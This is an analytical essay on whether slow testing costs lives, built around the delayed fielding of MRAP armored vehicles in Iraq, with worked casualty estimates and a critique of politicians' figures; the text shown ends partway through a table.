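# Does slow testing kill? The cost-of-delay argument from armored vehicles to AI

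## The armored vehicles dispute and the argument drawn from it

Proponents of the cost-of-delay argument reason that when people are already dying for want of a product, every further month of testing leaves them without it. They conclude that the testing itself causes deaths, and that beyond some point it causes more than it prevents. The cost of delay is the harm that occurs because a useful product arrives later than it could have. Critics of drug regulation have made the argument for decades. More recently, people have applied it to self-driving cars, medical software, military artificial intelligence (AI) and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans. Its best-known military form comes from the US war in Iraq. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed to move troops from their standard light vehicle into a heavier one that shielded them from bombs.

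### The Humvee, the buried bomb and the request of 2005

After the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, insurgents fighting US forces relied on improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that they laid beside roads or buried under them. Many were artillery shells wired to detonators. By July 2007 IEDs caused about 70 percent of American deaths, according to Joseph Biden's Senate speech *MRAP* (2007), and in the first half of that year they killed 309 Americans, or about 50 a month.

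Most of the troops travelled in Humvees, light utility vehicles that had gone to war with canvas doors. The Pentagon responded by adding steel to the sides and buying the up-armored Humvee, which has factory-fitted armor but keeps the original flat bottom. The armor helped against roadside bombs, but insurgents then began burying bombs in the road. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) listed the weaknesses of the ordinary Humvee and its retrofitted versions as a flat bottom, low weight, low ground clearance and an aluminum body. A flat floor channels the blast up through the middle of the vehicle, toward the people inside. Metal fragments hit them, a pressure wave damages their lungs, gut and ears, and the sudden acceleration drives the seats and floor into their bodies or throws them against the interior.

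The mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, is a heavy armored truck that carries its crew more than three feet off the ground above a V-shaped hull, whose sloping sides deflect a blast from below. Height also weakens the blast that reaches the vehicle. In a USA Today investigation that Biden had reprinted with his speech, Representative Duncan Hunter, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the blast was 16 times stronger for a vehicle one foot off the ground than for one four feet off. His figure is an inverse-square rule of thumb, not a test result. Engineers in South Africa and Rhodesia had developed the design in the 1970s, and the Pentagon had tested MRAPs in 2000 and bought a few for its bomb-disposal teams.

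On February 17, 2005, Marine commanders in Anbar province, in western Iraq, sent home an urgent need statement, a field commander's formal request for equipment outside the normal purchasing process. They asked for 1,169 MRAPs and wrote that the Marines could not go on taking casualties at the current rate "when a commercial off-the-shelf capability exists" to reduce them. Franz Gayl points out in *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* (2008) that they wanted MRAPs for the most hazardous missions, above all the long drives along the main supply routes, rather than to replace all of the roughly 4,000 Humvees the Marines had in their part of Iraq. Gayl, a retired Marine officer, was a civilian science adviser to the Corps and wrote the study for its headquarters.

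Marine officials at home stopped processing the request in August 2005, after settling on the up-armored Humvee. Commanders in Iraq asked again in 2006 through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who approved the request. The first contract followed in November 2006. Michael Sullivan, testifying to Congress for its audit office, the GAO, counted 21 months from the original request to that contract (*Defense Acquisitions*, 2009). The first vehicles under that contract arrived in February 2007.

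### What Gates said, and what others made of it

Gates had been in office four months when he read in the Pentagon's daily press digest that Marines riding in MRAPs had come through about 300 bomb attacks without a death. On May 2, 2007, he made the MRAP program the Pentagon's highest acquisition priority. He told reporters later that month that the report "certainly got my attention" (Donna Miles, 2007, *Gates Hopes to Get Better Armored Vehicles to Troops Faster*).

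His memoir *Duty* (2014) presents that day as one man against an institution. In the passages that Newsweek quoted, Gates recalls that "not a single senior official, civilian or military" backed his plan to buy thousands of MRAPs quickly, and that he issued the directive the same day anyway. He blames "largely nameless and faceless people" attached to their old plans. Gayl thought this gave Gates too much credit, because the Marines had been pleading for the vehicles since 2005 and Senators Biden and Christopher Bond had pressed Gates to move faster. But the memoir's version was the one that spread. Defense News (2016) repeated it, describing the program as a success of rapid acquisition in which bureaucracy blocked several earlier attempts until a leader at the top stepped in.

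Gates said the famous sentence on June 29, 2007, after a reporter asked how fast he could get MRAPs to the field. In the transcript, the Department of Defense's *DoD Media Roundtable With Secretary Gates and Gen. Pace* (2007), he replies that the manufacturers were still building up production. Officials had told him to expect 30 days to fit each finished vehicle with radios and other gear, then another 30 to ship it by sea. He had told them that this was not acceptable, and he wanted some of the vehicles to go by air. He said everyone involved had to look outside the normal bureaucratic way of doing things, because "for every month we delay, scores of young Americans are going to die."

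Gates did not mention testing in that answer. He was talking about steel, axles, radios and ships, and the Pentagon's news story that day, John Kruzel's *Gates Urges Faster Production of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2007), presents the remark as an appeal to industry. When another reporter asked whether he had evidence that the MRAP could withstand the largest bombs, he said "There is no fail-safe" and noted that a big enough IED could destroy an Abrams tank. He claimed only that the vehicle seemed to give significantly better protection. Three weeks later, with a funding request before Congress, the Department of Defense (2007) said even more cautiously that each month without MRAPs "could indeed cost lives."

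Afterwards, in October 2008, Gates complained more broadly that too many people in the department wanted a "99 percent solution" to a problem, even if it took years, when they could have a "75 or 80 percent solution" within months. This complaint about perfectionism applies to testing in a way that a complaint about shipping times does not.

Pete Hegseth, who runs what is now the Department of War, has since applied the argument explicitly to testing. In November 2025, in *Hegseth at National War College*, he argued that an 85 percent solution in soldiers' hands today is better than "an unachievable 100% solution, endlessly undergoing testing" or waiting for more technology. In a later address at a truck factory in Wisconsin, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Speech on the Arsenal of Freedom*, he credited Gates with cutting the red tape around the MRAP and said that the department now demanded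 the same speed "for absolutely everything." The argument is now much broader than Gates's original sentence, because Gates wanted faster delivery of a vehicle with a combat record, while Hegseth wants less testing of weapons in general.

### How the military tests equipment

The military tests systems in two ways. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications, such as whether the hull withstands a given explosive charge or the axles last a given distance. In operational testing, ordinary users try to do the real job with the system in realistic conditions. A vehicle that passes the engineers' tests can still be too wide for the streets it has to patrol.

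Pentagon policy normally requires full testing before troops receive a weapon, and each stage of a program is mostly complete before the next begins. For the MRAP, the department chose concurrent testing, which continues while factories are producing the system and troops are using it. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes the process. The Marine Corps gave contracts to nine companies and ordered four vehicles from each for blast and driving tests. Testing began in March 2007, with three overlapping phases of developmental tests. Phase one was a limited check of blast protection and driving, with some evaluation by users. In phase two, testers set the blast standard at the level the department wanted, added more miles and installed the radios and electronics. In phase three, they tested the vehicles against the newer, more powerful bombs the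 military expected to face, drove each one 12,000 miles, and tested for resistance to lightning, electromagnetic pulse and chemical contamination. Marines, sailors and soldiers meanwhile ran the operational tests on simulated missions like those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The first phase of testing addressed the most important question, whether the crew would survive. The department ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. GAO judged that this met an urgent need but also raised the risks to performance and cost, since any flaw found late would mean refitting trucks already in the field. The Army's evaluators eventually rated every model operationally effective and survivable, with limitations that included size, weight and mobility.

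Roy McGriff, the Marine officer who drafted the 2005 request, told USA Today in the article Biden reprinted that the military had to test the vehicles before it could trust them in battle. He said that "nothing happens fast enough when people are fighting and dying," but "you still have to make the right choices."

### The argument as a calculation

Slogans about delay are hard to test against evidence, and a formula is easier. The number of lives lost to testing is

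L = d × e × k × t

Here d is the number of deaths a month among the people at risk. Effectiveness, e, is the share of those deaths that the product would prevent compared with the best available alternative. Coverage, k, is the share of the people at risk whom the product would have reached during the delay. And t is the number of months that testing alone adds.

On the other side are the lives that testing saves:

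S = p × H

where p is the chance that the tests find a serious fault and lead someone to fix it, and H is the number of deaths the fault would otherwise cause before users noticed it and engineers repaired it. Testing costs lives on balance only if L is greater than S.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the result depends on the inputs. It assumes that there are 50 deaths a month, close to the toll from IEDs in early 2007, and that the new vehicle would prevent 67 percent of them, the low end of the range that Biden attributed to military commanders. The other inputs are invented.

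| Deaths a month (d) | Share preventable (e) | Coverage (k) | Months added by testing (t) | Lives lost (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 100% | 24 | 804 |
| 50 | 67% | 10% | 24 | 80 |
| 50 | 67% | 100% | 2 | 67 |
| 50 | 67% | 10% | 2 | about 7 |

The top figure is 120 times the bottom one, although every row assumes an equally deadly war and an equally good vehicle. Someone can defend the testing without disputing that MRAPs save lives, by showing either that testing took two months rather than 24 or that the factories could have supplied only a tenth of the troops in the meantime.

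Suppose the tests have a 5 percent chance of catching a fault that would kill 200 people. Then S is 10, which is more than the 7 lives in the bottom row, so testing is narrowly justified there. But 10 is far below 804. For S to exceed 804 at the same 5 percent chance, the fault would have to kill more than 16,000 people.

Coverage is the easiest input to overestimate or underestimate. The 1,169 vehicles the Marines requested equaled about 29 percent of their Humvee fleet, but they were meant for the deadliest roads, so they might have covered well over 29 percent of the deaths. But factories take time to reach full output. The services had ordered about 7,700 MRAPs by the end of June 2007, when Gates gave his warning, but manufacturers had built only 200, according to Sullivan's figures.

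When production starts slowly, the loss from a testing delay also depends on whether the factory keeps building during the tests. Suppose output climbs steadily from nothing to full coverage over a year, and testing takes two months. If the factory builds during the tests and releases its stock at the end, troops go without only the few vehicles they would have had in those two months. Coverage averages about 8 percent, and L is about 6. But if nobody will start the production line until the tests are over, the whole climb runs two months late. If the war lasts long enough, the eventual loss equals two months at full coverage, or 67 lives. Low coverage during a delay therefore doesn't prove that the delay caused few deaths.

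The formula also presents a choice between all of the testing and none of it, which officials rarely face. Each test has its own t and its own chance of finding a fault, so it makes sense to weigh each one separately. A week of blast trials on a new hull adds little delay and might uncover a fault that would kill hundreds. Months of endurance driving add much more delay and may uncover only faults like broken axles. Concurrent testing lets officials run the first kind of test before fielding and the second kind after it. This reduces t but keeps only part of S, because some people will already be riding in the vehicle when the later faults are found.

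The two sides of the comparison reflect two kinds of mistake. A false approval releases a product that does more harm than good, and a false hold keeps back one that would have done more good than harm. A good product stuck in needless tests is in a temporary false hold until they end, and L measures the harm from that hold. S covers slightly more than the harm from false approvals, because tests also catch faults in products that are worth having anyway, such as a truck that saves a hundred crews from bombs but kills two in rollovers.

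Nobody can observe either quantity directly, because both depend on what would have happened under a different decision. Investigators can count the soldiers who died in Humvees but can only estimate how many of them would have lived in MRAPs. Published estimates for the years of waiting run to hundreds of lives.

### What the argument takes for granted

To get from "people are dying" to "stop testing," a speaker has to assume several things, and the formula shows where each one enters.

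The argument assumes that testing caused the delay. Programs also lose months to budget fights, competing designs, manufacturing and shipping, and cutting tests would not recover those months. In *Duty*, Gates blamed mistaken assumptions about how long the wars would last, a risk-averse bureaucracy and budget decisions that officials made in isolation. Even people who blame testing seldom separate the time it takes from other delays. In Washington Technology's *The military's acquisition reform push means 85% ready is good enough* (2025), Margaret Boatner of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that getting from 85 percent of a requirement to 100 percent takes one or two years. But her figure covers technical development as well as tests, so it cannot be used as the value of t.

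The product must also work, and someone must know that it does. This was a fairly safe assumption for the MRAP, because the design was thirty years old and the vehicles had already been used in combat in Anbar. According to Miles, a Marine general told Congress in early 2007 that Marines there were four to five times safer in MRAPs than in armored Humvees, which would put e at 75 to 80 percent. A new product has no such record, so testing is needed to find e, and a speaker who plugs in a high figure beforehand is assuming the result of the test.

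The comparison with the best alternative can even reverse the argument. The officials who chose to bolt armor onto Humvees early in the war were themselves thinking about the cost of delay. "We shouldn't take four years to field something the kids needed yesterday," said Gordon Holder, a retired admiral who ran logistics for the Joint Chiefs until 2004, in the USA Today investigation. Up-armoring was an earlier 80 percent solution, quick and cheap, and it saved lives until the insurgents began burying bombs. When an enemy adapts, e changes over time. This is a reason to hurry, because protection is worth most before the enemy finds a way around it, but it is also a reason to test against the bombs he may use next as well as those he has already used.

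The argument also assumes that the skipped tests would have found little, meaning that p × H is small. This is most plausible for mature designs, which is why the MRAP program stuck to proven technology. It becomes less plausible the newer the product is. A clean record does little to support the assumption if nobody has yet looked for the fault.

Finally, the comparison treats a death caused by delay as equal to a death caused by a defect. Arithmetic cannot justify that moral judgment, and drug regulators have often weighed the two kinds of death differently.

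### Falling behind a rival

Advocates of faster fielding often mix the cost-of-delay argument with the argument that a rival will get ahead. In his 2025 speech, Hegseth spoke of "troops in harm's way," who have no use for a product still in testing, and also warned that America's adversaries were "moving fast." His statement that the department would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" could express either argument. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, quotes it in support of the second and names "falling behind" as the greatest risk now facing Pentagon buyers. It adds that the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that verifies whether new weapons work.

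The cost-of-delay argument and the argument from rivalry require different evidence. The first concerns people who are dying now from a cause that investigators can identify and count, and an earlier product helps them just as much if other countries, such as China, speed up too. The argument from rivalry can apply even when no one is dying. It concerns a future war that may never come, and the benefit of moving faster depends on what the rival does. If both sides cut their testing to the same degree, neither gains a lead and both own less reliable weapons. There may be good reasons to fear falling behind, but there is no d to put into the formula, and the deaths on Iraq's roads in 2007 are not evidence for the argument from rivalry.

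## Did testing delay the armored vehicles?

Commanders in Anbar asked for MRAPs in February 2005. The first units had the vehicles and could use them (initial operational capability) 32 months later, in October 2007, according to Sullivan's testimony, *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (2009). Only the months that testing added count toward t, so its value depends on what was holding up the vehicles at each point.

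| Period | Length | What held things up |
|---|---|---|
| February to August 2005 | 6 months | Marine staff reviewed the request, then dropped it in favor of up-armored Humvees |
| August 2005 to May 2006 | 9 months | Nobody took the request any further |
| May to October 2006 | 5 months | Commanders asked again and waited for approval |
| October 2006 to February 2007 | 4 months | Officials wrote contracts and a factory built the first vehicles |
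| February to October 2007 | 8 months | Factories expanded and technicians fitted radios, with tests running alongside from March |

### Twenty months without approval

A working group at the Marine Corps Combat Development Command, which decides what equipment the Corps needs, was supposed to study each urgent request and recommend a course of action. The Marine Corps Requirements Oversight Council would then decide whether to buy. The MRAP request never got that far. After Gayl alleged that official inaction had caused Marines' deaths, the Department of Defense Inspector General conducted 68 interviews to find out why the request had stalled.

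The Marine Corps Systems Command, which buys the equipment, saw a draft of the request in November 2004 and soon identified nine possible manufacturers. By the end of March 2005 the working group had sent its superiors an information paper, and the latest of the three surviving versions recommends buying a limited number of MRAPs immediately. That same month, after a briefing by midlevel officers, the assistant commandant asked for a review of whether a mine-resistant vehicle could replace the Humvee. The Combat Development Command could not show investigators that anyone had carried out the review.

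In June the commandant, the Corps' top officer, ordered up-armored Humvees to replace every Humvee in Iraq. One of his deputies relayed the order in an email that called the up-armored Humvees the best available protection. The general commanding Marine forces in the Pacific replied that the Corps needed MRAPs as well. On August 8, 2005, the working group told the council that the request had run into no problems and a solution was on its way. But the group never wrote the recommendation the council needed, and without an approved requirement, the Systems Command dropped its purchase plans. The tracking database has no entries between March 22, 2005, and November 7, 2006, when an information technology specialist closed the file. The commandant, by then retired, told the Inspector General that he had never meant his Humvee order to stop the MRAP request.

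Nobody in this account was waiting for a test result. The working group discussed cost, maintenance, whether such a heavy truck suited a force that travels light, and whether a "100-percent solution existed." That last question resembles the perfectionism Gates later complained about, but officials can hold out for a perfect vehicle for years without testing anything.

The second attempt went through the Joint Staff. Commanders asked for 185 vehicles in May 2006 and another 1,000 in July, and the regional headquarters, US Central Command, approved both requests on October 26. The Systems Command invited bids two weeks later. *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni, 2010), a University of Maryland case study, puts the time from the first formal request to an approved requirement at 20 months.

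Other purchases in the same years suggest how fast the military could move once it had decided to buy. Marines in Iraq asked for mine-resistant engineer vehicles in December 2003, and 27 of them deployed in October 2004. In April 2005 a joint task force released $92 million for 122 similar trucks for bomb-disposal teams. The first reached the field in August 2005, the month the larger request stalled. The US military also bought MRAP-type vehicles for the Iraqi army, and Gansler and colleagues note that these began arriving 90 days after the May 2006 contract. These purchases suggest that the Marines could have had their first few dozen vehicles without waiting for new tests. They don't prove that all 1,169 could have come as quickly, because the orders were small and the Iraqi one went to a production line that was already running.

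### The defenses

Dennis Hejlik, the general who signed the 2005 request, later defended the Corps' decision. He told investigators that the up-armored Humvee had met the threat at the time and that he had been planning for when insurgents found a way around it. He had expected a new vehicle within two to five years. By that standard the MRAPs were not late, since the first ones under the new contract arrived 24 months after he signed. He also described the request's term for the vehicle as "very generic" and a way to open a broader discussion, according to News On 6's *Marines Defend Delay In Fielding Bomb-Resistant Vehicles*.

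The document Hejlik signed is hard to reconcile with his explanation. The Inspector General pointed out that it gave the vehicles priority 1 and called the need urgent. The document also broke the 1,169 vehicles down by type, including 58 ambulances and 65 engineering and bomb-disposal trucks with a 50-foot arm. Hejlik gave his explanation more than two years after signing it, when senators and reporters were asking why the vehicles had taken so long.

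A better defense of the Corps is that up-armored Humvees were already in production. The Army had raised output from 51 a month in August 2003 to 400 a month by September 2004, and most attacks at the time of the request still came from the side. Buying more Humvees was the fastest way to protect more people in the summer of 2005. This justifies putting Humvees first, but it doesn't explain why the Corps stopped work on MRAPs, since the request was to use them alongside Humvees.

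Several Marine representatives recalled that the few MRAPs already in Iraq in 2005 broke down and were at times unusable. Of all the defenses, this one comes closest to a case for more testing. A driving trial that year could have shown how serious the problem was and what spare parts the trucks would need, but the competitive trials began only in March 2007. An earlier test might have shortened the delay by answering this objection.

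Marine officials also argued that in 2005 industry could not have built the vehicles in large numbers. Gayl replied that later production had proved them wrong. The production record supports him only in part. Manufacturers delivered 10 vehicles in February 2007 and 1,189 in December. Their total deliveries passed the 1,169 vehicles originally requested in October, 11 months after the first contract. But they did this with money and government priority that a Marine Corps program in 2005 would probably not have had. Limited capacity could well have spread delivery of the requested vehicles over more than a year, but it cannot explain the failure to order them.

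### Rival accounts of the cause

Gayl blamed mismanagement and competition for money. In his account, the Corps' planners wanted vehicles light enough for aircraft to lift and able to fit on the ships where the Marines store equipment. He thought they saw the MRAP as a threat to the budgets of vehicles already in development, above all an eventual replacement for the Humvee. Gansler and colleagues report that this replacement would not have been ready before 2012. Gayl found that the working group's recorded concerns were mostly about funding and moving money between programs, and he found no analysis of what another year of casualties would mean. The group's briefer proposed folding the request into existing vehicle programs.

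Gayl's explanation of why the request never reached the council is plausible but unproven. Guidance from his office kept him from interviewing or even writing to anyone in the organizations he was criticizing, so he inferred their motives from documents and his own experience as an adviser in Iraq. The Inspector General, who did interview the officials, confirmed that the request never reached the council but attributed this to the Humvee decision, which "apparently" deterred the staff from finishing their work. The investigators found no criminal negligence.

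*MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) blames the delay on the requirements process, through which the military decides what it needs. Critics of the Pentagon often don't distinguish this process from the acquisition system, which buys, tests and delivers the equipment. The paper largely clears the acquisition system, which delivered more than 10,000 MRAPs in about 18 months once it had an approved requirement and funds. It could start quickly partly because the Army had already tested a few prototypes.

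They argue that approval was slow because the armed services undervalued equipment for counterinsurgency, a kind of war that service leaders preferred to avoid and hoped would be short. Ignorance was not the cause, in their view, because American experts were recommending MRAPs for Iraqi forces early in the war. Some officials held that insurgents would build bigger bombs, so "you can't armor your way out of this problem." Others wanted to wait for a future vehicle that combined the MRAP's protection with the Humvee's mobility. The services were also slow to fund MRAPs. At a congressional hearing on March 13, 2007, four months after the first contract, Army and Marine generals still described the vehicles as an unfunded requirement, something they wanted but had not included in their budget.

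The acquisition system's speed in 2007 doesn't prove that it would have been fast in 2005. Sullivan attributed the program's success partly to its rating as the Pentagon's highest priority and to nearly unlimited funding, and warned that the department could not extend either to all its programs. If the Marine council had approved the request in 2005, the program might still have moved slowly on an ordinary budget.

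Gansler and colleagues add that planners expected a short war. George Casey, the top commander in Iraq from June 2004, predicted "very substantial reductions in troops by early 2006," and a large fleet of new trucks made little sense for an army that expected to leave soon. They also list the MRAP's size, since more than 70 percent of the world's bridges cannot carry it, and a worry that menacing vehicles would alienate the Iraqis whose help the troops needed. They sympathize with some of these concerns but reject them as excuses, because the planners offered no credible alternative.

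These explanations are compatible, and each describes a reason to withhold approval or money. In none of them is testing the obstacle. McGriff, who had asked for the vehicles and defended testing them, spent 2005 waiting for a decision to buy them.

### What the tests of 2007 rejected

The program office also ordered some vehicles before testing them. *Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program* (Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam, 2008) describes how the office divided the nine companies by risk, based on their designs, factories and past contracts. In February 2007 it ordered 395 vehicles from the five companies it considered low-risk, before testing any of their trucks. The high-risk companies had to pass the first phase of tests before they could get a production order.

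That first phase took place at the Army's test center in Aberdeen, Maryland. About 90 percent of it concerned survival and 10 percent driving. Testers set off explosives against vehicles with instrumented dummies inside. A platoon of soldiers and a platoon of Marines, all with operational experience, also tried out the trucks. A design needed a green rating (no deficiencies) for survivability and at least an amber rating (some minor deficiencies) for driving and for the users' trial. Company representatives stayed on site so they could change a design as soon as they saw a result and have it retested. The center had tripled the capacity of its blast ranges between December 2006 and March 2007, while the companies were still preparing their test vehicles, so the expansion added little or no delay.

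Four of the nine companies did not reach mass production. One could not deliver its test vehicles in time, and the Marine Corps canceled another's contract because, according to GAO, its vehicles did not meet minimum requirements, though Blakeman and colleagues say both companies missed the 60-day delivery deadline. The other seven entered the first phase, and two of them failed the survivability standard. One was Oshkosh Truck, an experienced military supplier. The other must have been Protected Vehicles Inc., since it had received an order in February and was not among the five companies that went on to mass production.

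GAO says that both companies' vehicles met the terms of the contract and that the government had accepted them before blast and driving tests revealed "multiple problems," the details of which are classified. By then the Pentagon had ordered vehicles from both companies that it never sent to the troops. GAO counts 110 of them, while Blakeman and colleagues give 160, at a cost of $23 million.

The risk ratings were poor predictors of the test results. Officials rated Oshkosh low-risk and were surprised when it failed. They rated International Military and Government, a branch of the truck maker Navistar, high-risk because it had never built an armored vehicle and its method of bolting the hull together was unproven. Its smaller model passed, and the company became the largest MRAP producer. The testers rejected its larger model, which survived the blasts but could not carry an acceptable load.

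Even though the idea was thirty years old and most of the builders were experienced, two of the seven companies that reached blast testing failed it. That failure rate is much higher than the 5 percent chance of a serious fault in the earlier illustration, and it counts in favor of testing before fielding. But we cannot tell from it how many lives the tests saved. A truck that falls short of the MRAP standard can still protect its crew better than a flat-bottomed Humvee, and rejecting such a truck would lead to more deaths unless a better one was available. The test results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two rejected designs were safer than the Humvee.

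### How many months testing added

Judging by the evidence, t was zero for the 21 months before the first contract. It was close to zero for the three successful companies that had production orders before the tests began, because their factories did not have to wait for the results. The Pentagon had ordered 539 vehicles by the end of February 2007, including 144 under the contract of the previous November. By the end of July, the manufacturers had delivered fewer than 400. They had more orders than they could fill, although larger orders in the spring might have led some of them to expand sooner.

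The tests could have delayed Navistar and Armor Holdings, the two high-risk companies that passed. Navistar had a production order by June 19, 2007, and Armor Holdings by July 13. If testing caused the entire wait from the start of March, it delayed Navistar by about three and a half months and Armor Holdings by about four and a half. The two companies accounted for 57 percent of the vehicles on order in mid-2008, so the delay would average a little over two months across the whole fleet.

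That figure is probably too high. Both companies needed part of the time to build their test vehicles, and the Pentagon was still deciding how many MRAPs it wanted and how to pay for them. Installing electronics also delayed the early trucks by about a month each during those months. GAO found that the first ten vehicles to reach the Navy center that installed radios and jammers waited two weeks for their turn, and the work took another two weeks. A reasonable range for t is zero to two months, compared with the 20 months spent getting the request approved.

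The figure is low partly because the program office chose not to wait for all the tests. Developmental and operational tests ran from March 2007 to June 2008, and under the Pentagon's usual policy, troops would have waited for most of them to finish. Manufacturers had delivered 9,121 vehicles by May 2008. Holding those vehicles back until testing ended could have made t as high as 15 months, so the cost-of-delay argument has force here against completing every test before fielding anything. But the program office had accepted that reasoning in February 2007, when it ordered vehicles it had not tested, more than two months before Gates made the program the Pentagon's top priority. It still required the high-risk designs to pass the blast tests before it would order them in quantity.

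Investigators who looked into the 2005 request recorded worries about cost, doctrine and maintenance, and nobody told them that the prospect of testing had put the Corps off. A defender of the broader argument could still argue, perhaps rightly for other programs, that officials who expect years of trials and paperwork may choose whatever is already in production and never start on the better product. Hejlik's expectation of two to five years fits that argument. Blakeman and colleagues describe another example that fits, in which the program office was told to obtain a formal assessment of whether MRAP technology was mature, even though the vehicles were already in combat.

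Gates's case is much stronger as an argument about bureaucracy. Marine staff let an urgent request lapse without any senior board deciding to refuse it, and the vehicles came in large numbers only after Congress and the defense secretary pressed for them. Cutting tests would not have fixed that. To fix it, the Marine Corps added a step in 2008. The Combat Development Command must now send every urgent request to the council for a decision.

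## How many lives would earlier armored vehicles have saved?

In late June 2007, Senators Biden and Bond wrote to Gates that "621 to 742 Americans" killed during the delay would have survived in MRAPs. They counted from February 2005, when the Marines asked for the vehicles. In his Senate speech the next month, Biden counted from the invasion in March 2003 and reached 938 to 1,120. Both estimates assume that everyone at risk could have had an MRAP from the first day.

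### The senators' arithmetic

Biden started from a Brookings Institution count of 1,400 American deaths from IEDs in Iraq between March 2003 and June 2007. He said military commanders expected MRAPs to reduce IED deaths and injuries by 67 to 80 percent, which works out to 938 to 1,120 lives saved. The same calculation for the 309 deaths in the first half of 2007 gave him 207 to 247. The letter's range of 621 to 742 fits this method too. Dividing 621 by 0.67 and 742 by 0.80 gives about 927 both times, which must be the number of IED deaths the senators counted since February 2005.

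The letter's estimate holds only if all 927 people would have been riding in an MRAP when the bomb went off, including anyone who died the week the request was sent. The senators did not subtract troops on foot. The 2005 request also included too few vehicles to cover everyone. The Marines had asked for 1,169 MRAPs, 5 percent of the roughly 23,000 that Biden said were needed in 2007.

The 67 percent at the low end of Biden's range is less cautious than it looks. Lamb and colleagues quote General Robert Magnus of the Marine Corps, who told Congress in March 2007 that MRAPs could "cut casualties by perhaps as much as two-thirds." Biden used this maximum as his low estimate. In the same testimony, Magnus called MRAPs "up to 400 percent more effective" than up-armored Humvees. If he meant five times as safe, that is an 80 percent reduction, and both ends of Biden's range came from Magnus.

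Biden also described a weapon that MRAPs were not yet built to stop, the explosively formed penetrator, a roadside bomb that drives a shaped charge through a vehicle's side armor at high speed. He told the Senate that an MRAP that could resist it appeared to be "many months away." Lamb and colleagues report that penetrators never made up more than 5 to 10 percent of IEDs but caused 40 percent of IED casualties. Biden's multiplication includes most deaths from penetrators among those MRAPs would prevent.

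The estimate is too low in one respect, because the percentages compare MRAPs with up-armored Humvees, and many early victims had less protection than that. In September 2004 the Army had only 5,330 of the 8,105 up-armored Humvees it needed in Iraq. An MRAP would have improved these less protected soldiers' chances by more than 67 to 80 percent, although an up-armored Humvee would have provided part of that benefit sooner.

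### The same sum with a production schedule

A fairer estimate allows for the time it takes to build trucks. Suppose the Pentagon had signed its first contract in February 2005 instead of November 2006, and the factories had followed their real schedule, 21 months early. Deliveries would have passed 1,169 in January 2006 and 9,121 in August 2006. Each vehicle needed about two more months for radio installation and shipping. The calculation below treats 10,000 MRAPs, the number Lamb and colleagues give for Iraq in December 2008, as full coverage. For simplicity, it spreads the 618 deaths before 2007 evenly over the months.

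| Period | IED deaths | Average coverage | Deaths among people with MRAPs available |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2005 | 134 | 0% | 0 |
| July 2005 to March 2006 | 242 | 6% | 15 |
| April to October 2006 | 188 | 52% | 98 |
| November and December 2006 | 54 | 94% | 51 |
| January to June 2007 | 309 | 99% | 306 |
| Total | 927 | | 470 |

Applying the senators' percentages to 470 deaths gives 315 to 376 lives saved, about half their estimate. Even this range is generous, because it assumes that the Pentagon approved the vehicles in the month the Marines asked for them and that a program in 2005 would have had the money and priority that Gates gave it in 2007.

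The same method shows that a short delay can lead to many deaths. If Marine staff had approved the request after their six-month review, the vehicles would have saved between 185 and 220 lives by June 2007. That is 130 to 155 fewer than without the review, which would have pushed the arrival of most of the fleet into the worst months of the war.

The Marines asked for only 1,169 vehicles, not 10,000. Suppose the Pentagon had bought just those, on the same schedule. If Anbar accounted for a third of all IED deaths and the vehicles covered half of those, they would have saved about 75 to 90 people by June 2007. Both shares are guesses. The estimate is probably too low, since approval might well have led to larger orders once commanders elsewhere saw the results, but it is the closest match to the decision the Marine Corps faced.

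Lamb and colleagues also estimated how many lives MRAPs would have saved if fielding had started in 2005 and followed the later timeline. Their chart shows 4,221 actual American deaths through 2008 and 2,612 if MRAPs had saved 65 percent, a difference of 1,609. They describe the reduction as applying to IED deaths only, but the difference is too large for that. If MRAPs prevented 65 percent of IED deaths, saving 1,609 people would require about 2,475 such deaths after February 2005. The senators' count gives 927 up to June 2007, so the other 1,548 would have had to occur in the next 18 months. That is 86 a month, at a time when violence was dropping sharply from a peak of around 50 IED deaths a month. The chart probably applies the 65 percent to deaths from every cause, and it greatly overstates the number of lives lost to the delay.

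### How much safer an MRAP was in a blast

The Pentagon's claims about the vehicle's protection changed from year to year. The Marine general who called MRAPs four to five times safer in early 2007 was describing a fleet of 65 vehicles in Iraq, according to Joint Base Charleston. That ratio cannot have come from the report that impressed Gates, of 300 attacks without a Marine's death, because zero deaths would make the ratio infinite, so the general was probably counting injuries too.

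The perfect record had ended by May 2008, when Gates said that six soldiers had died in 150 attacks on MRAPs and that the casualty rate was one-third that of Humvees (AFP's *Mine-resistant vehicles save soldiers' lives* (2008)). A 2012 essay in Diplomatic Courier, by the sibling of a Marine who had survived two bombs in MRAPs, gives more detailed rates for the same period. Six percent of troops in MRAPs were killed or injured, compared with 15 percent in Abrams tanks and 22 percent in up-armored Humvees.

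Later claims were higher. Gates told USA Today in 2011 that MRAPs were ten times safer than Humvees (Vanden Brook, 2011, *Gates*). The next year Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said that people in MRAPs were "between nine and 14 times less likely to be killed." According to *Official says MRAPs made the difference in wars* (2012), his figures came from investigators who examined craters, damaged trucks and wounds after roadside blasts in Iraq and Afghanistan, and from testers at Aberdeen who blew up 200 MRAPs with dummies inside.

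The newspaper reported Carter's statement as "as much as 14 times more likely to survive," which cannot be true. If 22 percent of people in an up-armored Humvee were killed or hurt, at least 78 percent survived, so even a perfect vehicle would raise survival by a factor of less than 1.3. The Diplomatic Courier essay has the same problem, describing troops in MRAPs as "17 times more likely to survive."

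The claims agree better when each becomes a percentage reduction, which is the e in the formula for lives lost to delay.

| Claim | What it counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
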